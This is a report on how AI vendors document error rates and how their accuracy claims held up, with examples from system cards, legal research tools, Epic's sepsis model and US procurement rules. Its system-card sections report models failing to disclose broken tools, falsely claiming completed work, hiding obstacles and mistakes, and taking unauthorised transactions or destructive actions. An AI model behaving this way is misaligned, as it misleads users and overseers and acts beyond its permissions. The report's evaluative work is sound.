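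### Honesty about finished work

A claims assistant can also mislead by misreporting what it did. When its connection to the policy database fails, it can report that it couldn't look up the excess, and the handler then looks it up by hand. But if it supplies a plausible figure from memory without mentioning the failure, the handler may rely on a wrong figure.

In the broken search tool test in its Astra card, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally need a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final message fails to acknowledge the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge it ten times as often as Astra. A related test counts misleading final reports on coding tasks, including false claims that the model had completed an action, checked its work or had access to a tool. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on that test was four times Astra's.

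The text gives these results only as ratios, so a buyer needs to get the actual rates from the accompanying charts. A tenfold improvement could mean a fall from 50% to 5%, or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI also picked coding tasks likely to bring out dishonest reports, so it doesn't expect the rates on those tasks to match normal use.

OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that it includes in all its own products to prevent this kind of deception. A vendor that builds a claims assistant on the model writes its own instructions and may not have thought of this problem. The test conditions may therefore be closer than ChatGPT to what that vendor's customers will get. An insurer can ask how the vendor has instructed the model to respond when a tool fails, and can check the answer by disconnecting a tool.

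Progress on honesty can also reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, less than eleven weeks after the Astra card. According to its summary, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This finding appears to come from the test in the card's section on what OpenAI calls blocker deception. The summary doesn't give the size of the change, but an insurer whose vendor upgraded automatically in November may have received a more capable assistant that was also less likely to disclose what had gone wrong.

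Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also measures invented inputs and false claims that a task is complete. These measures are probably more relevant to a claims department than the closed-book score, because staff will rarely ask the assistant to recall a fact from memory but will often give it an incomplete file. If a hospital forgot to attach the discharge summary, the insurer wants the assistant to report that it is missing. A low rate of invented inputs in Anthropic's tests would be encouraging, but the rate would still depend on the files and instructions Anthropic used.

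Developers also disclose failures outside their cards. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had described six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, and had set out how it would report such incidents in future. The six cases show that these failures happen outside tests designed to provoke them, but not how often, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well. A buyer that reads only the release-day card will miss these disclosures.

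### Professional tasks

The health section of the Astra card is the closest to an insurer's subject matter. OpenAI used HealthBench, a public test of health conversations, and HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' work. Graders give an answer points for each rubric criterion it meets. Longer answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length.

| Test (score out of 100, adjusted for length) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
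|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a health score of either 95.5 or 36.6 for the same model. OpenAI recommends the Professional version for comparing leading models because it thinks the original is close to the point where score differences are mostly noise.

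On HealthBench Professional, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its length penalty is (3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 × 1.47, or about 3.5 points, which lowers its raw score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the same adjustment lowers its score from 57.2 to 51.8. Comparing one developer's adjusted score with another's raw score could therefore mislead a buyer by several points.

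None of these scores is an error rate, because an answer can lose points by leaving out useful advice as well as by including something dangerous. A score of 64.7 therefore doesn't mean that 35% of the answers were wrong. The figures support a ranking of models for health work, with a modest gain for Astra, but they are not a basis for deciding how many medical summaries a person should check.

OpenAI provides something much closer to an error profile for office software. It gave its models tasks in messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales applications and counted unintended outcomes. The tasks were deliberately tricky, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a *confirmation policy*, instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default.

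| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

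The table covers wrong actions rather than wrong statements, but it is still very useful to an insurer because it separates types of error that have very different costs. It also shows how much the harness matters. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the confirmation policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, almost as much as replacing it with the newer model did. The policy made no visible difference to data leaks from Astra. An insurer that plans to let an assistant issue payments would want to know whether the vendor's product includes the policy, but shouldn't rely on it to prevent leaks.

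The rates themselves won't carry over, since OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble.

### Versions, settings and corrections

The version that a developer tested may differ from the one on sale. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is offered for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The closed-book test ran on the Mythos 5.1 configuration. The difference is unlikely to matter for most questions about household insurance, but a drug company has more reason to ask which version was tested, because the safeguards could make Fable 5.1 refuse some questions that Mythos 5.1 answered.

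The labels in a card can also be wrong. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and corrected it two days later. Among other changes, Anthropic replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the effort level reported as Fable 5's best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, from "max" to "high". A customer who had read the first version might have paid for the maximum setting, believing it gave the best result on that kind of work.

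On September 22, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI also revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original tests. The same day, it added a note that it had updated some of its alignment tests since release, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The card now contains two sets of alignment results for one model. Both companies deserve credit for listing these changes openly, but a vendor's brochure that quotes a card without its date may contain a figure that the developer has withdrawn.

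Scores also depend on the reasoning-effort setting. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of Astra carried a disclaimer that its evaluation scores were the maximum at any effort setting. More effort usually costs more and takes longer, so a vendor may well choose a lower setting than the one that produced the published score. If the best setting varies from test to test, no single configuration that a customer can buy will match all the scores.

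Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI's Astra system card does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations. They also thought that choosing the best result from repeated runs under different conditions helps a developer's marketing. A buyer can partly address this by asking the vendor which effort level its product uses and requesting the score at that level.

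### The cards against the four questions

The table applies the four questions from the first section to the parts of each document that cover accuracy, honesty and professional work. The Google and Moonshot rows describe older documents, whose dates are shown.

| Document | Names the condition? | Gives the error rate there? | Covers doubt or abstention? | Identifies version and setup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
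| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Partly: flagged conversations, a missing search tool, types of office error | Yes for office errors; in a chart for flagged conversations | Partly: whether the model admits that search is unavailable | Partly: model, some effort levels and some instructions |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), closed-book test | No: 41 topics, no results by topic | No: a net score for all topics together | Yes: fewer abstentions than Mythos 5 | Yes: Mythos 5.1 configuration, no search |
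| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | No: hallucination as a general limitation | No: accuracy only | No | Partly: model and benchmark |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Yes: hard reasoning, unclear tool definitions, unnecessary tools | No | No | Partly: model and benchmark |

OpenAI comes closest to a full set of answers, though mostly for conditions it created to provoke failures. Moonshot's list of situations in which the model misbehaves may be more immediately useful to an engineer, even without numbers. An insurer would learn the most from a document that listed the conditions customers meet in their work and how often the model fails in each.

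### Surveys of many cards

These four developers are among the best known, and surveys of larger groups show how typical their practices are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, scores major developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, including how they build them and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop reflects changed criteria, and the index also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the lower average doesn't mean every developer became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

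Firms that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than the others. This may be because business customers asked for more information, or because firms that already documented their models carefully find it easier to win such customers. Either way, IBM's score is good evidence that a commercial developer can disclose a lot. The index measures only disclosure, so a high score does not mean that a company's models make fewer mistakes.

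Smaller developers often leave limitations and evaluation out of their model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Cards usually described how the model was trained, but only about one in six had a section on limitations, and about as few had one on evaluation. Many of these cards come from students and hobbyists, so the figures are weak evidence about OpenAI or Google. They matter to an insurer whose vendor has built a product from small open models, for example one to read invoices and another to sort emails.

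The same researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models then rose somewhat. If better cards attract users, developers have a commercial reason to write them. But downloads are free, and the experiment doesn't show whether people used the models more carefully after reading the cards.

Even when the information exists, a buyer may struggle to find it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation for five leading models, and counted 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A procurement officer comparing three vendors therefore can't just look up the same section in each document. The project then used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models, and hallucination was among the areas where they lost the most points. The scoring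 gave extra weight to safety topics, so gaps there lost more points.

### The developers' case

Developers can fairly reply that they don't write these cards for procurement officers. The contents list of the original Astra card supports that reply. OpenAI gives about one page to hallucinations, 23 to alignment and 28 to *monitorability*, meaning how well people and software can detect misbehaviour by following the model's reasoning. The card opens with seven points about the safety of the launch, and none concerns ordinary factual errors. Its main readers are presumably regulators, safety researchers and people who want to know whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Those readers have good reasons to want the pages on subjects other than hallucinations, and an insurer benefits from them too, though less directly.

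This explains why the error figures are limited, but buyers still have no other source for them. Only the developer can test the model across many fields before release, and it publishes the results of such tests in the card.

A more substantial objection is that a general model has too many uses to profile completely, unlike Mitchell and colleagues' smile detector, which had a short list of conditions to test. But a partial error profile seems quite feasible. Anthropic describes its test as covering 41 topics, so it must have been able to sort the answers by topic. OpenAI could sort its flagged conversations into law, health, finance and so on. Both companies would have to check that each group was large enough to give a stable rate, but they wouldn't need a new kind of test.

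Developers may also worry that readers will misuse the figures. If OpenAI published an error rate of 30% for flagged legal questions, a competitor could quote it as the rate for all legal work. The warnings in the Astra card show that OpenAI takes this risk seriously. Publishing a second error rate, from ordinary use, would reduce the risk.

OpenAI already does something similar for misbehaviour, though doing it for factual errors would be harder because somebody has to establish the right answer to each question. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its staff's tasks differ from outside customers' tasks, so it treats the result mainly as evidence about its own internal use. An insurer should be just as careful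 with any rate a developer publishes. It could use a figure for legal questions in general to decide where to test first, but it has to measure the rate for its own policies from its own claims files.

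## Product documentation and accuracy claims, and how they held up in independent tests

The insurer's staff will use a product rather than a bare model. The companies that host models or build on them write separate documents for customers, which tend to be cautious and give few numbers. Advertising is bolder, and researchers and regulators have checked several vendors' accuracy claims.

### Documents for customers

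Shift Technology, the claims-software vendor from the first section, runs its models on the kind of service covered by Microsoft's *Transparency note* for Azure OpenAI. Microsoft warns that a model may "fabricate content that might sound reasonable but is inaccurate", and that a response can misrepresent even a trusted source. The second warning is particularly relevant to insurers, because a claims assistant works mostly from documents.

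Microsoft also considers the service unsuitable where accurate, up-to-date facts are crucial. It makes exceptions when people review the output, or when the customer is searching its own documents and has verified that the service suits the purpose. Much of a claims department's work depends on those exceptions, so the insurer has to do the verifying.

Among the intended uses, Microsoft lists a question-answering application that "doesn't generate answers ungrounded in trusted source documentation". This presumably describes what customers should build, since Microsoft warns later in the note that answers can stray from their sources. A procurement officer could easily mistake it for a statement about performance.

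Microsoft retired the Transparency Note for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, on February 17, 2026 and moved the contents to an "application card". It still publishes a Transparency Note, updated in November 2026, for the version of Copilot that individuals use with a personal account, so a buyer who searches for "Transparency Note" may find the wrong document.

The application card describes tests of whether Copilot's answers are supported by their sources, whether the citations are relevant and how good the responses are. The test material included factual questions, summaries and tasks requiring several documents, and language models did much of the grading. This is close to what an insurer would want to test, but Microsoft gives no results. Microsoft names models from OpenAI and Anthropic and says it matches them to the needs of each feature, but it doesn't list which feature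 uses which model. For known limits, it refers readers to the Azure OpenAI note and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so someone who wants to know about errors in Word summaries can't tell which to read.

Microsoft argues in both documents that accuracy is too narrow a measure, because two users can disagree about how useful the same output is. That is true of a draft email but not of a fact such as the excess on a household insurance policy, and much of what people ask an office assistant for is facts of that kind.

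Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes AI Service Cards. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025) is the frankest of these documents about the model sounding more confident than it should. It warns that the model's text may be "fluently written with a degree of confidence that is unwarranted" by the model's knowledge, and so may mislead a reader. AWS also says the model isn't designed to give specialised advice in fields such as medicine, law or finance. It lists 15 languages, of the more than 200 supported, for which it optimised the model, and tells customers to check output in the others carefully.

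The percentages AWS gives are for safety. The model responded safely to over 98% of about 6,400 prompts designed to draw out harmful content, and to 95.8% of 1,400 prompts that invited biased answers. On general knowledge, AWS reports only that its Nova models "perform well", given the limits of the technology. It tested them on multiple datasets, so it must have had figures it could have published.

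It also measures robustness, by testing several slightly different wordings of each prompt and counting the model as correct only if it gets every version right. AWS doesn't publish that score either, but an insurer can easily copy the method. An ordinary test could miss an assistant that gives the right excess when a handler asks "What is the excess?" but the wrong one for "How much does the customer pay first?"

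The card's example test uses a catalogue entry for bin bags. AWS suggests checking the text for contradictions of the supplied facts, offensive language, missing product details and poor organisation, and having several people judge each output. Adapted to a claim file, this would be a decent start for the insurer's own test.

A buyer who checks these documents against the four questions from the first section will find no error rate for factual mistakes. Microsoft and AWS name some failure conditions, including languages other than English and events after the model's training, but most are broad. Both warn that wrong answers can sound right, but neither reports how often a model hedges or abstains. AWS at least ties its card to one model and one release date, and promises to notify customers of new versions and give them time to move. That promise applies to AWS's own customers, so an insurer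 that buys from a vendor would need the vendor to pass the notice on.

In their defence, the hosts argue that accuracy depends on what the customer does with the model. AWS gives the example of two applications that summarise meetings, and says they will make different mistakes if one works from an automatic transcript and the other from typed notes. This is a good reason to describe the setup behind an accuracy figure, but a weaker reason to omit the figure. On this point, Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its healthcare agent service contains only a disclaimer that accuracy and reliability "may vary and are not guaranteed".

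### Why narrow services get more specific warnings

Microsoft is much more specific about speech recognition. In its Azure OpenAI note, it says poor sound, background noise, overlapping voices, vocabulary and accents can make a transcript worse, and advises customers to specify the language of each recording. An insurer that transcribes calls from drivers beside a motorway can act on that list, for example by having a person check the registration numbers.

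The difference probably has more to do with the task than with candour. A transcript has one right version, so a tester can count the words that the software got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words spoken to get the *word error rate*. The tester can then add traffic noise to the same recording and count again. A claim summary has many acceptable versions, and nearly anything about the claim might affect the summary.

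A host can still be specific about a general model. Microsoft warns that GPT-5.4 is more likely than earlier versions to produce harmful content when it summarises. The warning names a version and a task, though it doesn't cover factual errors. Microsoft also lists editing code, writing long texts and making complex decisions as weak areas for the model that operates a computer's mouse and keyboard. Similar warnings about factual errors would be quite useful even without error rates, which Microsoft doesn't give for speech either.

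### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Marketing departments have been less careful. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, promoted AI tools as a solution to invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters claimed to avoid hallucinations by relying on content from Westlaw, which it owns, and one of its executives spoke of reducing them to nearly zero.

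The tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the language model along with the question. This should help, because the model no longer has to answer from memory. But the search can return the wrong document, or the model can misread what it is given.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues from Stanford and Yale tested three of these products on 202 legal questions. They wrote or collected the questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could suspect them of picking ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. Legally trained graders graded every answer by hand. When another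 grader independently marked a sample of 48, the labels agreed about 85% of the time.

They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. A refusal, or a correct answer without citations, counted as incomplete. The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
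|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but complete answers from Ask Practical Law AI were about twice as likely to mislead a lawyer as those from Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI often failed to give a complete answer, probably because it searched only Thomson Reuters' practice guides rather than court decisions, and these incomplete answers kept its overall hallucination rate down. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

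Many of the errors came with a link to a real case. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. When asked about notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it supplied a real case by somebody else. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer can discover an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to learn that it doesn't support the answer. An insurer's assistant could fail in the same way by quoting last year's policy and providing a working link to it.

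LexisNexis's claim was defensible only if "hallucination" meant a link to a document that doesn't exist. By that standard, as the researchers point out, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free of hallucinations. At Thomson Reuters, one executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases and laws, and another for any plausible response that is completely false.

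With 202 questions, the 17% hallucination rate for Lexis+ AI has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The researchers aimed for realistic questions but also wanted to find errors that retrieval doesn't prevent, so a firm's everyday questions might produce fewer. But errors were only slightly more common on questions about particular courts or recent changes than on general ones, so the questions designed to expose errors don't explain the result. The study also found that all three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 alone. That comparison somewhat favors the products, because GPT-4 had no documents to search and the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

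Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the team published its first results. LexisNexis released a second generation of its product after the team finished testing the first. This time it said "our promise is not perfection", though it kept the claim about linked citations. The underlying models have improved greatly since the spring of 2024, so the table is no guide to which product to buy today. The problem of definition remains, because any vendor can still report a low figure by counting only invented sources.

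### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, which isn't a language model, gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that alerts staff. A low score for a patient with sepsis resembles a confident failure, since the software gives the nurse no reason to look again.

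Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test covering about 38,000 hospital stays. Epic had given customers AUROC figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. AUROC measures how well the model's scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the threshold they examined, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Epic objected that the team had left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model.

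*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version of Epic's model scored between 0.47, which is worse than guessing, and 0.83 in later tests elsewhere. One suspected cause of the gap between Epic's results and the outside results was that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well in a test by flagging patients they were already treating. A hospital that knew about this input could have asked how well the model performed on patients whom doctors had not begun to treat.

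In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed about 227,000 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model. Epic did well in this test, the most recent discussed here. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own. The AUROCs in the study ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site on the same patients.

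To compare the sites, they set each threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
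| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

So Epic's claim was sound, but a hospital couldn't have planned its staffing from it. Michigan had about 41 sepsis cases per 1,000 visits. The model caught 25 of them, missed 16, and flagged about 160 patients who didn't have sepsis. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 25. The figures are worse for nurses who respond to individual alerts. They would have had to look into 21 to 35 alerts for every one that came within 12 hours before a case of sepsis.

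MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a smaller share of correct flags than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. The same thing happens with insurance fraud. Suppose a detector catches 60% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 4% of honest ones. If 100 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, it flags 60 of them along with 36 honest claims, so most of its flags are right. If only 10 are fraudulent, it flags 6 along with about 40 honest claims, so nearly seven in eight flags are wrong. The AUROC would be the same in both cases. A vendor that quotes AUROC should also tell the buyer how many false alarms to expect at the buyer's own fraud rate.

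The last column of the table is based on the most precise failure condition in the vendor material discussed in this section. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if blood count results aren't back, because its own tests found those scores too variable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total. An early warning might not have helped much with patients who were already ill on arrival. Still, a hospital that read only "60%" would have expected the model to catch more cases, and the difference depends on how quickly the hospital's laboratory returns blood counts, which Epic can't know.

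The results may slightly overstate the model's performance. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert could have prompted a doctor to place those orders. They looked for signs of this and found that the recorded rate of sepsis hadn't changed after the new version arrived. All four systems tuned the model first, so the study doesn't show how well it performs without tuning.

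The researchers got Epic's own figures from a video meeting with two people from the company in February 2025. According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the old one. A hospital reading the good 2026 results therefore needs to check which version it has.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two figures are equal, so a hospital would have needed the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to tell the claims apart.

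A rate that low is very hard to establish. A tester who checks a sample and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly three divided by the sample size. To support a claim of fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one clinician. Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test, more than 5.4 million according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But a company that has software do the checking can count only the errors the software catches, so if the software misses half of them, the reported rate will be half the true one.

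The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and that Pieces might have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. They settled in September 2024. Pieces must either clearly define any measure it uses in its advertising, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains, or have a third party substantiate its claims, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It must also give customers much of what a buyer would want from any vendor: documentation of its products' intended use, the kinds of data behind them and their known limitations, with enough information for a hospital to watch for patterns of inaccuracy.

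Pieces paid no penalty. It told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement runs for five years, though Pieces pointed out that the state could end it after one. The state alleged that the rate was inaccurate, but the settlement did not establish one that both sides accept. The case is therefore much weaker evidence about the product than the Stanford and sepsis studies are about the products they tested. It is better evidence that "less than one in 100,000" means little until the vendor explains what it counted and how.

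### Workado

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%, according to the commission; random guessing would average 50%.

Workado agreed to an order, final that August, that bars it from making claims about the accuracy of such tools without reliable evidence. It also had to notify customers about the settlement and report to the commission on its compliance. The commission did not have to show that 98% was wrong for every kind of text. The product worked only on academic text, and Workado didn't mention that condition when it advertised the figure. A university checking essays might have had reasonable results with the tool, while a marketing agency checking blog posts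 would have accused many honest writers.

### The missing piece of information

In each case, a few lines about how the vendor arrived at its figure or promise would have warned the buyer. Law firms needed LexisNexis's definition of a hallucination. Hospitals needed to know what Pieces counted as severe and how many summaries it had checked, and Workado's customers needed to know what kind of writing the 98% referred to. The published accuracy of Epic's second version held up, but buyers still needed the number of false alarms at a workable threshold in a hospital with a similar share of sepsis patients.

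None of this is a trade secret, and a vendor needs most of it to calculate a rate. A buyer can ask for it by email before negotiations start. If the vendor can't answer, it probably hasn't measured the rate it advertises.

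## What United States federal purchasing rules require

Federal agencies in the United States have written rules on what to ask an AI vendor. The rules are in two memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, and a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies. They don't cover a private insurer's purchases, but they may still help the insurer, because a vendor that has prepared an answer for the government can easily send it to other customers.

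### The two memos

OMB issued the first memo, M-25-22, on April 3, 2025, to cover AI purchases in general. In it, OMB instructs agencies to give vendors "clear and specific requirements", according to *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government. OMB later cited M-25-22 as grounds for asking vendors to update their disclosures when they add AI features to a product under contract.

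The second memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is more specific about what agencies must request when they buy a language model. OMB director Russell Vought issued it as M-26-04 on December 11, 2025, to carry out the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order has two "unbiased AI principles". Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires it not to slant its answers towards a political dogma. The memo therefore treats accuracy as part of a policy on bias, which helps explain why the memo is an awkward tool for a buyer mainly worried about errors.

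An agency must request four things from every vendor:

1. The acceptable use policy.
2. The model card, system card or data card. Vought notes that vendors rarely have all three.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
4. A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants a claims assistant like the insurer's, and a vendor offers one built on GPT-6 Astra. The vendor could meet the whole list with OpenAI's usage policy and system card, some tutorials and an email address. The agency would have a chart of Astra's hallucination rates on flagged ChatGPT conversations, but might have no information about errors in the product it is buying.

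The inbox could become the most informative of the four. Truth-seeking is one of the principles, so a user can report a false answer as a violation, and over time the vendor would collect a list of failures that customers encountered in real work. But Vought doesn't require the vendor to share that list, so a second agency buying the same assistant wouldn't necessarily have it.

An agency may ask for more, depending on how it plans to use the model, and several of the optional items are much closer to what a buyer needs. One is benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. If a model gets 92% of straightforward questions right and 61% of ambiguous ones, the agency learns that ambiguity is a failure condition and roughly how much it lowers accuracy. It still can't tell whether the other 39% were wrong answers or sensible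 requests for more detail, so it should ask for those counts separately.

An agency can also request the system prompts that guide the model when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. These prompts show the vendor's instructions but are weak evidence of how the model behaves. In Moon's tests of small open models, setting a stricter threshold in the prompt hardly changed how often the models abstained.

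If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency can ask what the vendor added, including its own prompts, filters and further training. That covers much of the harness. Other optional items include steps to make outputs factual, tools for comparing models, and features that make a model cite its sources.

Vought says agencies should, where practicable, avoid forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An error rate is much less sensitive. Extra requests should concern actions directly relevant to the two principles. A request for calibration data seems to qualify, because the first principle requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where appropriate. Vought also accepts that a reseller may know little about a model, and that what it can find out depends on the developer's willingness to help.

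Agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor could therefore lose the contract for withholding its system card, but a card that contains no error rates still meets the minimum requirement.

The memo applies to solicitations issued after December 11, 2025. Where practicable, agencies should also add its requirements to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, and some contracts that agencies sign now will outlast it.

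### The GSA clause

GSA's clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, goes directly into contracts. It took effect on October 19, 2026 as a *class deviation*, which lets GSA depart from its own purchasing regulation for a class of contracts before completing formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems. The clause takes precedence over conflicting terms in the vendor's own agreements.

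The duty on accuracy is fairly weak. The contractor (the vendor that signs with the government) must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Will (2026) quotes the full sentence in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a report for the news site FedScoop. The sentence ends with a duty to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, but its grammar makes it unclear whether "reasonable efforts" also qualifies that duty.

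A wrong answer doesn't by itself breach a duty of reasonable efforts. The benefits agency would find that duty hard to enforce without knowing what the contractor had tested and what it did about the results.

The duty to acknowledge uncertainty also doesn't cover many confident failures. It applies when the available information is incomplete or conflicting, but models often make errors when the information is complete. For example, an assistant may report the wrong date for an injury even though the claimant's file states it clearly. The only uncertainty is whether the model read the file correctly. "Incomplete" doesn't naturally describe information that the model was given but failed to take in, though an agency could argue that it does.

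According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a contractor that finds a material change for the worse in the model's performance, truthfulness or safeguards must tell the government within seven calendar days. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects the contractor found.

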